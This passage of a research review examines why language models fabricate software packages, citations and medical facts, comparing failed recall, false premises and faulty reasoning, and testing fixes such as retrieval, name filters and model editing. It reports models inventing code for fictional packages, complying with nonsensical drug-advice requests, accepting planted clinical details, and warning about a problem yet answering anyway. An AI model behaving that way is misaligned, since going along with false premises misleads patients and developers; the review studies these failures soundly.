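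Whether a subject has unusually many broken links to sources can also depend on the model. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that three models with web search gave in 32 fields. In medicine, 17.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not work, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. GPT-5.1's rate in medicine was 7.1%, slightly below its overall rate of 8.5%. However, some of the dead links had once worked, so not all of them were fabricated, and Rao and colleagues did not measure confidence.

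### What a stable error can mean

A model may repeat an error because it learned a false statement. A strong pattern could also lead it to the same guess every time, even if the training text never contained the error. For example, Hillier and Lieberman are the most likely authors for a title that resembles theirs, and "huggingface-cli" is a similarly natural guess. A model can even repeat an error on a question it has the knowledge to answer.

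Models seem to make up most of their false references rather than copy them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found little overlap between the references that models invented and the fabricated ones already in published papers, though by its own account the study does not establish a shared mechanism. The overlap could grow as more false references enter the literature. Copying could also become more common with package names. Alibaba's installation instructions once contained the false name "huggingface-cli", and a model trained on that text could learn the error as a fact.

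Learned falsehoods would be a second cause of fabrication, but probably not one confined to a single domain. Old tutorials use the DataFrame.append call that pandas has removed, just as old medical texts still recommend aspirin. The unstable errors, where the model's answers vary, include invented references, many faulty programs and some false drug facts. Confidence therefore seems to depend more on the type of error than on the subject. The instability these errors share is only modest evidence of a common cause, because a model's answers vary on almost any difficult question, whether the model lacks a fact or reasons badly.

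Researchers could distinguish learned falsehoods from guesses based on strong patterns by searching the training text of an open model, such as OLMo, for the errors it repeats every time. If the text contains the false package name or the outdated dose, the model probably learned it there. If not, the model is more likely to be repeating a guess.

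## When does a model fabricate although it has the knowledge?

A model can give a false answer even when it has stored the right one. Suppose it learned in training that metformin, a diabetes drug, is dangerous for people with severe kidney disease. It may fail to recall this and recommend the drug. It may recall the danger when asked directly, yet agree with a user who writes that metformin is safe for these patients. Or it may recall the danger but misread a laboratory result and conclude that the patient's kidneys are healthy.

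Failed recall, false premises and bad reasoning are alternatives to missing knowledge as explanations of fabrication. If invented software packages mostly came from missing knowledge and false medical advice mostly from bad reasoning, the two would probably need different remedies even if the same training pressure encouraged both.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

To separate facts that a model never stored from facts it fails to recall, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They collected eight answers to each prompt and calculated

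g = c / (c + i),

where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. They count a fact as stored if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two prompts that repeat the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They count it as known only if g exceeds 0.5 on all four of a set of ordinary questions. Two of these follow the order of the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

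By this test, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first.

Some of the gap arises because the test for storage is easier to pass than the test for knowledge. The storage test requires a model to pass at least one of two prompts, while the knowledge test requires it to pass all four questions. If the model had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would pass the storage test 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) but the knowledge test only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Real prompts about the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller.

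The effect of reasoning before answering is better evidence for failed recall. By reasoning first, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce immediately, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so the extra text probably helped the models find the fact. Almost every model also found reverse questions harder than direct ones, but not when it could choose from a list of answers, so the models could evidently recognise answers they failed to produce.

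Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It could immediately recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited fifth and 84.6% of those from the most visited fifth. So when errors become more common as facts become rarer, as in Niimi's study of references, that doesn't prove the knowledge is missing.

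Smaller models had stored fewer of the facts. The 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion-weight version had failed to store 23%. Most studies of probes and neurons use models in this size range, so the errors they examine may come more often from missing knowledge, and less often from failed recall, than errors in frontier models do.

Nobody appears to have run this test on packages, references or drugs, which training text may cover less well than Wikipedia's facts. Failed recall may explain why the model MiniMax-M3 invented the Java function "CompletableFuture.delayedRun". The same class has a real function, "delayedExecutor", whose name the model may have stored but failed to produce. Researchers could check by giving the model the start of a real program that uses "delayedExecutor" and seeing whether it completes the name.

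### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on questions that a model had already answered correctly. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and asked each model every question six times, after three sample questions with answers. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong, and dropped the few questions with mixed results. Then they asked about the known facts again with a different introduction, such as an instruction to be accurate or a message from a hesitant user.

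With the new prompts, the models got 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. These prompts had only one sample question instead of three, which may explain some of the errors.

Errors on known facts were a small part of the total. On one of the two question sets, Llama failed all six attempts at 31% of the questions, so errors on known facts would make up about a tenth of its errors. On the other set, they would make up about a twentieth. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall. The two studies used very different models, and they also define knowledge differently. If Llama had stored a fact but could never produce it in answer to a plain question, Simhi and colleagues would count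 the fact as unknown, while Calderon and colleagues would count the error as a recall failure.

Simhi and colleagues tested their division between known and unknown facts by steering the models towards the activity that accompanies true answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known trivia facts and about 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Steering adds no facts, so the difference supports the division. The smaller effect on unknown facts suggests that the models had stored a few of those too, or guessed them.

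Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high confidence, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of confidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) identifies such errors by checking that the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, gives a wrong answer, and has confidence above a set threshold. It builds on a 2024 method by Simhi and colleagues for finding errors that occur despite knowledge.

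Confident errors also recurred more often than other errors when the prompt changed. When confidence was measured by token probability, Llama's sets of confident errors under different prompts overlapped by 26% on average, compared with 5% for same-sized random sets of its errors. A confident error that recurs across prompts is therefore not necessarily a falsehood the model learned from its training text.

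### False premises about software

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that were impossible to fulfil. One request named "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that does not exist, and 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

The models fabricated code for 94% of the requests that named fictional JavaScript packages, but when a request misspelled the name of a real package, they caught the mistake 86% of the time. General caution cannot explain the difference, and the models showed little of it. They wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to similar requests that were possible.

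A misspelled name conflicts with the correct spelling, which the model has probably stored, but a fictional name need not conflict with anything, because no text lists all the packages that don't exist. The 94% therefore reflects both acceptance of a false premise and missing knowledge. If these models check whether a name is familiar, the check rarely stopped them.

Some answers show that the model had detected the problem. Of all hallucinated answers, 66% contained no warning, while 19% warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then supplied the code anyway. Such warnings appeared in 29% of hallucinated answers from the three models that hallucinated least, and in 4% of those from two of the oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a suspect request and only later to decline it.

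However, most of the warnings concerned impossible tasks, not invented names. The study's breakdown implies that roughly 86% of the answers that used a nonexistent package or function had no warning. This figure is approximate because a human reader agreed with the automatic labels for this behaviour only 67% of the time.

Models also hallucinated more often when asked for an example for a company's internal documentation (64% of requests) than when the request came from someone learning the language (43%). Neither wording indicates whether a package exists, so missing knowledge alone would not produce this gap. However, each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain part of it. The pattern resembles the over-compliance that Gao and colleagues linked to H-neurons.

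### False premises about patients and drugs

A stricter test of false premises uses facts the model is known to have. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) asked five models to write letters saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The request makes no sense because the two are the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen are. The models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests. These models are now old, but they fabricated medical advice although they knew the relevant fact.

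Medical Economics (2025) reports another test, in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave six models 300 case descriptions, each containing one invented disease, laboratory value or clinical sign. The models accepted and often elaborated on the invented detail in up to 83% of cases.

The software vendor Respan reports that the models' average error rate was 65.9%, and that a one-line warning in the prompt lowered it to 44.2%. The warning supplied no medical facts, so the models seem to have had the knowledge to avoid about a third of these errors, unless the warning also made them doubt real details. Respan also reports that in a 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 had an error rate of 65%, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o.

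Wording matters in medical advice, as it does in code. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a later study of false claims in hospital notes and other texts. The study's senior researcher, Eyal Klang, concludes that how a claim is written influences models more than whether it is correct. Models can treat a false recommendation as standard care when it is written in the style of a discharge note, the summary a hospital writes when a patient leaves.

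### Bad reasoning from correct facts

In a comparison of 11 models on seven medical tasks, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the tests. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to gaps in knowledge. This is the most direct estimate for medicine, but physicians can only infer the cause from the answer, and a model that lacks a fact may produce an argument that looks like bad reasoning.

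HLTH (2026), a health-technology network, describes a patient whose dry cough began before her first dose of enalapril, a blood-pressure drug. Several models attributed the cough to the drug, and some recommended stopping it. The models were right that enalapril can cause a dry cough, but it could not have caused one that began before the first dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included the fact that the cough came first, but its conclusion did not take this into account.

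Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested knowledge and reasoning separately in six models. One of their cases is a woman with severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The model has to decide whether the case supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that the treatment will control her blood sugar and protect her kidneys. In a separate check, it has to say whether this dose is unsafe for her. Across four types of reasoning, the models averaged 91.8% on the checks but 25% on the main questions, and 4% on the main questions of the type that includes the metformin case.

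These figures probably exaggerate how badly the models reason. Guessing at random among three answers would score 33%, so a score of 4% suggests that the models consistently used the labels differently from the researchers. One model answered that the metformin claim was left open because the drug is not known to protect the kidneys, which misses the danger but is not absurd.

The labels are not always clear. For trials without a comparison group, the template's label for the claim that a drug works is "contradicted", but Jullien and colleagues elsewhere treat "neutral" as the correct answer. Each type of reasoning also had only ten cases.

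In the knowledge check, the model is given the relevant fact and judges whether it is true, but in the main question it has to recall the fact itself. Models can recognise facts that they fail to produce, so some of the apparent reasoning failures may be recall failures.

Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning also improves the recall of single facts, so an improvement from it does not settle the matter either. In medicine, it does not always help. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without it on 87 tasks based on real clinical texts, such as health records. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of 95 models, and the drop was largest for the weaker ones.

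Missing knowledge plays little part in some cases involving code. One of Dasu and colleagues' requests is for a program that always takes two locks in the same order, but in which one part takes A before B and another takes B before A. The contradiction is in the request, so a model needs no obscure fact to find it.

The hallucination rate on the wider group of theoretically impossible tasks fell from 84% in models with up to about 7 billion weights to 32% in those with at least 80 billion. For fictional packages and other invented software features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This suggests that the two kinds of error have partly different causes even within code. However, the models differed in more than size, because the researchers ran those with up to 32 billion weights in compressed form and the larger ones at full precision.

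### Does a request for papers act as a premise?

Asking for five papers on a topic implies that five suitable papers exist. For a broad topic they do, and the model's difficulty is naming them. In Chen and colleagues' lists of 15 references, for instance, the first two were the most accurate. The request may have pushed the models past the papers they could recall, but it did not contain a false premise.

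On a narrow topic, a user may request more references than exist. Linardon and colleagues came close to doing this when they asked GPT-4o for at least 20 references on digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, because few trials exist. But the request was not strictly impossible, since GPT-4o could have cited related work instead of trials.

In the clearest example, from the code benchmark, Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models to implement the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", a method they had made up, and all 17 hallucinated. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, described the method in the style of a paper and credited it to a mix of real and invented authors, so a false premise about an algorithm also led to false attributions.

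No published study appears to have measured how often this happens with ordinary requests for references. Researchers could choose topics on which they know every paper and compare "Name five papers on this" with "Are there any papers on this, and if so, which?". If the model invented fewer papers in answer to the second question but still named the real ones, the first question's assumption that five papers exist would seem to matter. Researchers could also vary the number of papers requested. If a model gives three real papers when asked for three but adds two invented ones when asked for five, the number requested is probably causing some of the fabrication.

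### What researchers have measured in each domain

| Domain | Failed recall | False premise | Bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Not measured | Fabricated code for 94% of requests naming fictional JavaScript packages, partly from missing knowledge | Hallucinations on 32% to 84% of theoretically impossible tasks, depending on model size |
| Citations | Not measured | Isolated examples, no rate | Not measured |
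| Medicine | Not measured separately | Accepted planted details in 65.9% of cases on average | 64% to 72% of remaining errors, in physicians' judgement |

Readers cannot work out the mix of routes within a domain from these percentages, because some are shares of requests designed to mislead and others are shares of errors. The recall column is empty because Calderon and colleagues, like Simhi and colleagues, tested general knowledge rather than code, citations or medical advice.

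The mix of causes probably differs between domains. Medical advice often requires a model to combine several facts about a patient, which leaves more room for bad reasoning than a request for a paper's title and authors. But false premises mislead models in both code and medicine, and in both, the wording of the prompt affects how often this happens. Going along with the user is therefore the best-supported candidate for a shared cause. However, the drug-name test shows this in models that have the relevant fact, while the tests with fictional packages mostly do not.

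## Which errors disappear when the model is given documents?

Researchers can also use retrieval to test whether an error came from missing knowledge. If a model gives the wrong maximum dose of a drug, they can add the drug's leaflet to the prompt and keep everything else the same. If the model now gets the dose right, it had either never learned the dose or failed to recall it. If it still gets the dose wrong, the error has at least one other cause.

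### Failed search or misused document?

In ordinary use, a system has to find the document first, so an error may remain only because the search returned the wrong page. Researchers can check this by asking each question with no document, with whatever the search finds, and with the correct document.

| No document | Search results | Correct document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model lacked the fact or could not recall it, and the search supplied it |
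| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The search missed the document, or other results distracted the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model misused a good document, or the error had another cause |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The search results misled the model |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran all three versions on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*. In each task, the model had to fill in a missing function call, given a few lines of code and the output they should produce. On 44.9% of the tasks, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B failed without documents but succeeded with five search results. On another 11.8%, it succeeded only with the correct document. On 4.1%, the search results turned a right answer into a wrong one.

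Chen and colleagues attribute the 11.8% to failed search, but distraction probably explains some of it. In one task, the search returned the pages for two functions, "starts_with" and "ends_with", and the model used the wrong one. It chose correctly when it had only the right page.

With the correct document alone, the same model solved 79% to 90% of the tasks, depending on the library. The document's example contained the line the model had to write, so the test was unusually easy, and missing knowledge can't explain the remaining failures. For 133 functions, the researchers could supply a different example, and four models then solved 66% to 83% of the tasks, compared with 41% to 56% without a document. All four did even better when the researchers deleted the example, so the models had probably followed it too closely.

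### Three domains in one benchmark

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing code, citations and medicine. The benchmark has 200 opening questions about coding and 250 each about research papers, medical guidelines and law. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The prompts tell the model being tested to cite a source for every factual claim.

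For topics other than coding, an automatic judge takes up to five claims from each answer and looks for the cited sources, reading the full text where it can. It checks whether each source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For coding, the judge searches the whole answer for packages, functions and options that don't exist, and counts the answer as a hallucination if it finds any.

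Fan and colleagues tested two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with and without web search.

| Domain | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (share of answers) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Research questions (share of claims) | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines (share of claims) | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
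| Legal cases (share of claims) | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |

The hallucination rates for research and medicine are almost the same in every column, and search cut both by about a third for GPT-5.2 and by about two thirds for Opus. This similarity may reflect a common cause, but it could also come from the scoring. A true statement about a drug counts as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong guideline to it, so the medical questions partly test citations. For the same reason, GPT-5.2's 74% rate in medicine is not the share of its medical statements that were false.

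In coding, search halved GPT-5.2's rate, while Opus's rose slightly. With 600 answers in each condition, that rise could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues used the providers' default search settings, so Opus may have searched less often for coding questions. In law, search helped Opus but not GPT-5.2. The benefit depended on both the model and the domain, and two models are too few to tell which matters more.

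With search, Opus's four rates are all between 29% and 33%. The coding rate is measured per answer and the others per claim, so their similarity means little.

### Sources that don't exist and sources that don't fit

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report separately how often a claim's source does not exist and how often the source does not support the claim. The judge is told to fail a claim on the second check whenever it fails the first, so subtracting the first rate from the second gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

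| Share of research claims | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source does not exist as described | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Source exists but does not support the claim | 45.7% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 22.5% |

Search removed most of the nonexistent sources for both models. Among claims with a real source, the share that the source did not support fell from 64% to 48% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus. GPT-5.2's share of all claims with a real but unsuitable source hardly changed, because more of its sources were now real.

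Some of these remaining errors may be search failures. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they may have described papers they had not read in full. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopaedic pages, and Fan and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the difference between them. The benchmark never gives the model the correct source, so it cannot show whether an error arose because the model had not read a paper or because it had misread it. In news, finding the page seems to be the harder part. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about a study by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, reports that finding relevant reports was the weakest step for six models with web search.

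The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims, all from research questions, its verdicts on whether a claim was supported matched those of two human readers 88% of the time. Errors of that size matter most for the lower rates, such as those for Opus with search.

### Code: rare functions and common ones

An older experiment shows why search can help in one case and do harm in another. For *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) wrote 622 tasks that each required one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. They classed a function as rare if it appeared at most 10 times in a large public collection of code, and common if it appeared more than 100 times. A call was valid if the function existed and was given its required inputs.

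The researchers also controlled the quality of the search. In the main test, it returned the right page only half the time.

| Valid calls by GPT-4o | Rare functions | Common functions |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.6% | 93.7% |
| Documentation every time | 47.9% | 54.6% |
| Documentation only when the first attempt looked doubtful | 55.4% | 94.2% |

Documentation helped GPT-4o with functions it had probably seldom seen but badly hurt its performance on familiar ones. Retrieving the wrong pages seems to have caused the harm. In StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, documentation stopped hurting performance on common functions once the search found the right pages more than 80% of the time. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) describes other work in which irrelevant context made code for larger projects worse.

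The precaution in the last row of the table was to have the model first write a call without help, and to fetch documentation only if the function was missing from an index or part of its name had a probability below 0.8. For common functions, the system fetched documentation in only 3.4% of cases.

Jain and colleagues also varied what the document contained. When the search always found the right function, giving StarCoder2-3B only the function's name raised its valid calls from 41.8% to 52.7%. Adding a short list of the function's inputs raised them to 86.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about how to call the function rather than from its name. Invented packages are a different kind of error, because the name itself is wrong.

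Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, ruled out failed search as a cause of errors by putting the correct documentation in the prompt. They collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries made after the models' training data ended, and asked 11 models to write programs using each new or changed function. With only a short description of the change, 74.6% of the programs made some use of it, and 42.6% of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures were 92.9% and 66.4%. So the share of all programs that both used the change and ran rose from about 32% to about 62%.

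Among programs that adopted the updated function, the share that ran rose to about 74% when the models were asked to reason first and then check their own code. Nearly half of the remaining crashes were unrelated to that function. Another 27% came from wrong inputs, and 16% from false assumptions about what the function does, such as calling a method that its result does not have.

Some models ignored the document. GPT-4o mini received the page for a new function, "numpy.unique_values", but used the older "numpy.unique". In another program, it gave a SciPy function the option "genz-malek", which does not exist. Ashik and colleagues call this a hallucination, but SciPy has an option called "genz-malik", so it looks more like a copying error. In both cases, the model failed to follow a document rather than lacking the knowledge it needed. The models are old, and the newest ones may follow documentation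 better.

### Citations: from search to lookup

Errors in references should fall most when the model is given documents, because a database can supply the correct title, authors and date for almost any paper. Two studies from April 2026 tested models that already had web search, then added a separate checking tool.

Rao and colleagues looked for dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. In ten systems with web search, 3% to 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy. Those pages probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. These models may have made up some addresses even though the search tool gave them real ones.

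The rates also differed between research agents, which run many searches to write a long report. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the 13% rate, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. More searching evidently does not guarantee fewer invented links.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, but when the researchers opened a sample of these in a browser, most worked. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, still had 7.5% dead links because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

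This study did not check whether the pages behind working links supported the claims. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested whether models get the details of references right. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers and asked for entries in BibTeX, a standard format for references. The models searched the web for 97% of the papers, but only 50.9% of their entries were correct in every detail.

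The models got 92.7% of individual details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new for the models to have memorised. Gemini still got 83.4% of the details right for these recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude. Differences in memory can hardly explain this gap, so it probably comes from how well each system searched and used the results.

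Few of these errors were fabrications. Of all the details, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% belonged to a different paper.

The researchers then had a program fetch the official record of each paper and asked the models to revise their entries. Fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and correct details from 83.6% to 91.5%. The revision made a correct detail wrong only 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and looked up the record in a single step. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the same program to build much of their answer key.

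### Medicine: what the search found and what the model used

Medical search is harder because a question may need several facts from different sources. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge each step. The study used 200 questions, half from patients and half resembling medical exams. The researchers used expert answers to list the facts that a good answer to each question should contain, 1,924 in all. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without 16 passages from a standard medical search.

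The search often failed to find the required facts. Only 21.8% of the passages it retrieved contained any of them, and for 31% of the questions, no passage did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the facts. GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages and Llama only about a quarter, and most of the passages each model cited were irrelevant.

Documents made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included them in its answer.

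The experts also recorded whether each required fact appeared in the answer, which separates failed search from poor use of what it found.

| Passage containing the fact | GPT-4o, no documents | GPT-4o, documents | Llama, no documents | Llama, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

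When the search missed a fact, the models left it out more often than they had without documents. Llama in particular seems to have relied on the passages instead of its own knowledge. Even when GPT-4o cited a passage containing a required fact, the fact was missing from its answer a third of the time. These errors are omissions, not fabrications, but they show that supplying a good document doesn't guarantee a complete answer. Comparing cited with uncited passages gives weaker evidence about cause, because a model that uses a fact will tend to cite its source.

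The models also invented references in medical answers even when the prompt supplied real sources. About 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's matched none of the supplied passages. The researchers checked a subset of these unmatched references by hand and could not trace 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's to a real work.

Kim and colleagues improved the search by rewriting the questions and filtering out irrelevant passages. Across five sets of medical questions, this raised Llama's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points compared with using no documents. For the much stronger GPT-5.4, ordinary search lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. With the improved search, accuracy was still 1.0 point lower than with no documents, which could be chance. GPT-5.4 may have already learned most of what such passages contain. If so, its remaining errors would come from other causes, such as faulty reasoning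 or facts too specialised for the search to find.

### What is left in each domain

In both code and medicine, documents help most where the model's own knowledge is weak, as with GPT-4o on rare functions and Llama on medical questions. They can make results worse when that knowledge is strong and the search is poor, as with GPT-4o on common functions and GPT-5.4 in medicine. The BibTeX study had no condition without search, so it cannot show whether references follow the same pattern.

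In code and citations, lookup also reduces errors in names more than errors in content. It removes most dead links and nonexistent sources, but models still pass the wrong inputs to real functions and cite real papers for claims the papers don't support. Fan and colleagues suggest that function names and paper titles appear all over the web, while the details are often available only in the full text. This could explain why models know the names better, but not why they still get details wrong when the text is in the prompt.

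| Domain | Errors after lookup | Was the right document in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 34% of programs that adopted a change did not run | Yes |
| Citations | 22% of BibTeX entries had a wrong or missing detail | Only where the lookup found the record |
| Medicine | 33% of required facts missing from GPT-4o's answers | Yes, in a passage the model cited |

These percentages measure different things and come from different models, so their similarity is a coincidence. Only some of the errors are fabrications. The code failures include ordinary bugs, and the medical errors are all omissions. Of the three areas, code has the clearest cases of a model inventing something even though it had been given the correct document.

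### One remedy for several causes

Even if documents removed every fabrication in all three domains, this would not show that the errors had one internal cause. Three models might recommend the wrong dose of a drug for different reasons. One never learned the dose, another learned it but can't recall it, and the third learned an outdated one. The same leaflet could correct all three, because each model could copy the dose from it instead of retrieving it from its weights.

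A difference between domains would be equally hard to interpret. A package registry has one entry for each name, while the evidence on a treatment may be spread over dozens of papers. If documents corrected more errors in code than in medicine, this could be because searching is easier in code, even if the same mechanism produced the errors in both domains.

A better comparison would put the right document in every prompt. Researchers could ask the same models about packages, papers and drugs, each time supplying a short text that contains the one fact needed. As a control, they could supply an equally long text about something else to measure how much the extra material distracts the model. If models copied the fact correctly in all three domains, most of the difference that search makes would come from finding and selecting documents. If they copied package names reliably but still changed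 doses, that would be stronger evidence of a separate problem in medicine than any current comparison provides.

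## Do fixes made in one domain carry over to the others?

Retrieved documents can correct an error whatever its cause, so the success of retrieval in several domains is little evidence about whether their errors share a cause. Fixes that change the model itself are more informative. If invented packages, false references and false drug claims come from one fault, training that repairs it in code should also help in medicine; otherwise, it should help only in code.

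### Lists of valid names

The most effective fix for invented packages blocks the invented names without changing what causes the model to invent them. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that controls a model's output while the model writes. Once the model writes "pip install", the command that installs a Python package, the program sets the probability of a token to zero if it could not lead to one of the 706,618 names on PyPI. If the list held only "numpy", "numba" and "pandas", a model that had written "num" could continue with "py" or "ba" but not with "eric". The model can end the name only when it has written a complete name on the list.

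The researchers tested the program on five open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using prompts designed to provoke invented names. The models invented 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages they named without the program, and none with it. Four of the five named almost as many packages as before, and the fifth named more. Answers took 7% to 28% longer to write with the program.

Retraining was less effective than PackMonitor and lowered the models' coding scores. After earlier researchers retrained two of these models on examples without invented packages, the models still invented 2.7% and 10.3% of package names. Their scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test, fell from 72.6% to 45.7% and from 18.3% to 4.3%. PackMonitor left HumanEval scores unchanged, as expected, because it acts only when the model writes an install command.

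A filter like this should work equally well whether fabrication has one cause or several, so its success is not evidence for either view. The filter guarantees only that a name exists. A model that was about to invent a name has to switch to a real one with the same beginning, and the researchers did not test whether these replacements suited the task. If an attacker had registered a commonly invented name, the filter would let it through.

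A database of scholarly works could do a similar job for references. A filter could allow only titles in the database and, after each title, only the recorded authors, year and journal. This would prevent invented works and false author lists. But no database contains every book, report and preprint, so the filter would also block some real references. It also could not check whether a work supports the claim it is cited for.

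Clinical advice has no equivalent list, because whether a dose is right depends on the patient. Drug names do form a list, but restricting a model to it could be dangerous. If the model had written "dim" as the start of "dimicillin", a made-up name, the filter might push it towards "dimenhydrinate", a real drug for travel sickness. A pharmacist who can't find dimicillin will ask questions, but one who is asked for dimenhydrinate might simply dispense it.

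### Editing the model

Model editing is a better test of a common cause because it changes how the model chooses names. Liu and colleagues, a different team, added small trainable parts to five blocks of weights and trained them on only 50 prompts at a time. The training made real package names more likely and invented ones less likely, and it penalised other changes to the model's predictions.

The method needed all three parts. Without the reward for real names, the share of answers that named at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%. Without the penalty for invented names, the models invented 56% of the names they gave, up from roughly 44% before any editing. Retraining all the weights suppressed real names even more. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed both the invented names and the real ones from install commands.

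The edit reduced fabrication by 65% on new prompts of the same kind, but by only 13% in code. For one model, DeepSeek-Coder, the reduction in code was only 4%. A better general sense of what exists should have carried over to any task that involves package names, and perhaps to papers and drugs. These results look more like learning to handle one type of request than repairing a general fault.

The measurement may exaggerate how much the benefit shrank. The researchers used the unedited model to translate each program's import lines into the names of the packages it needed. That model could have invented names, which no change to the edited model would remove.

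No published study appears to have tested such an edit on references or drug names. The experiment would be easy to run, because the added parts take up less than a megabyte and the edited models can answer any prompt. Researchers would need to check that the models still named real papers and drugs as often as before.

### Methods for general facts, applied to packages

Researchers have also tested whether fixes carry over in the opposite direction, from general facts to code. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven defences across four programming languages and eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Other researchers had developed four of these defences to make models more accurate in ordinary text.

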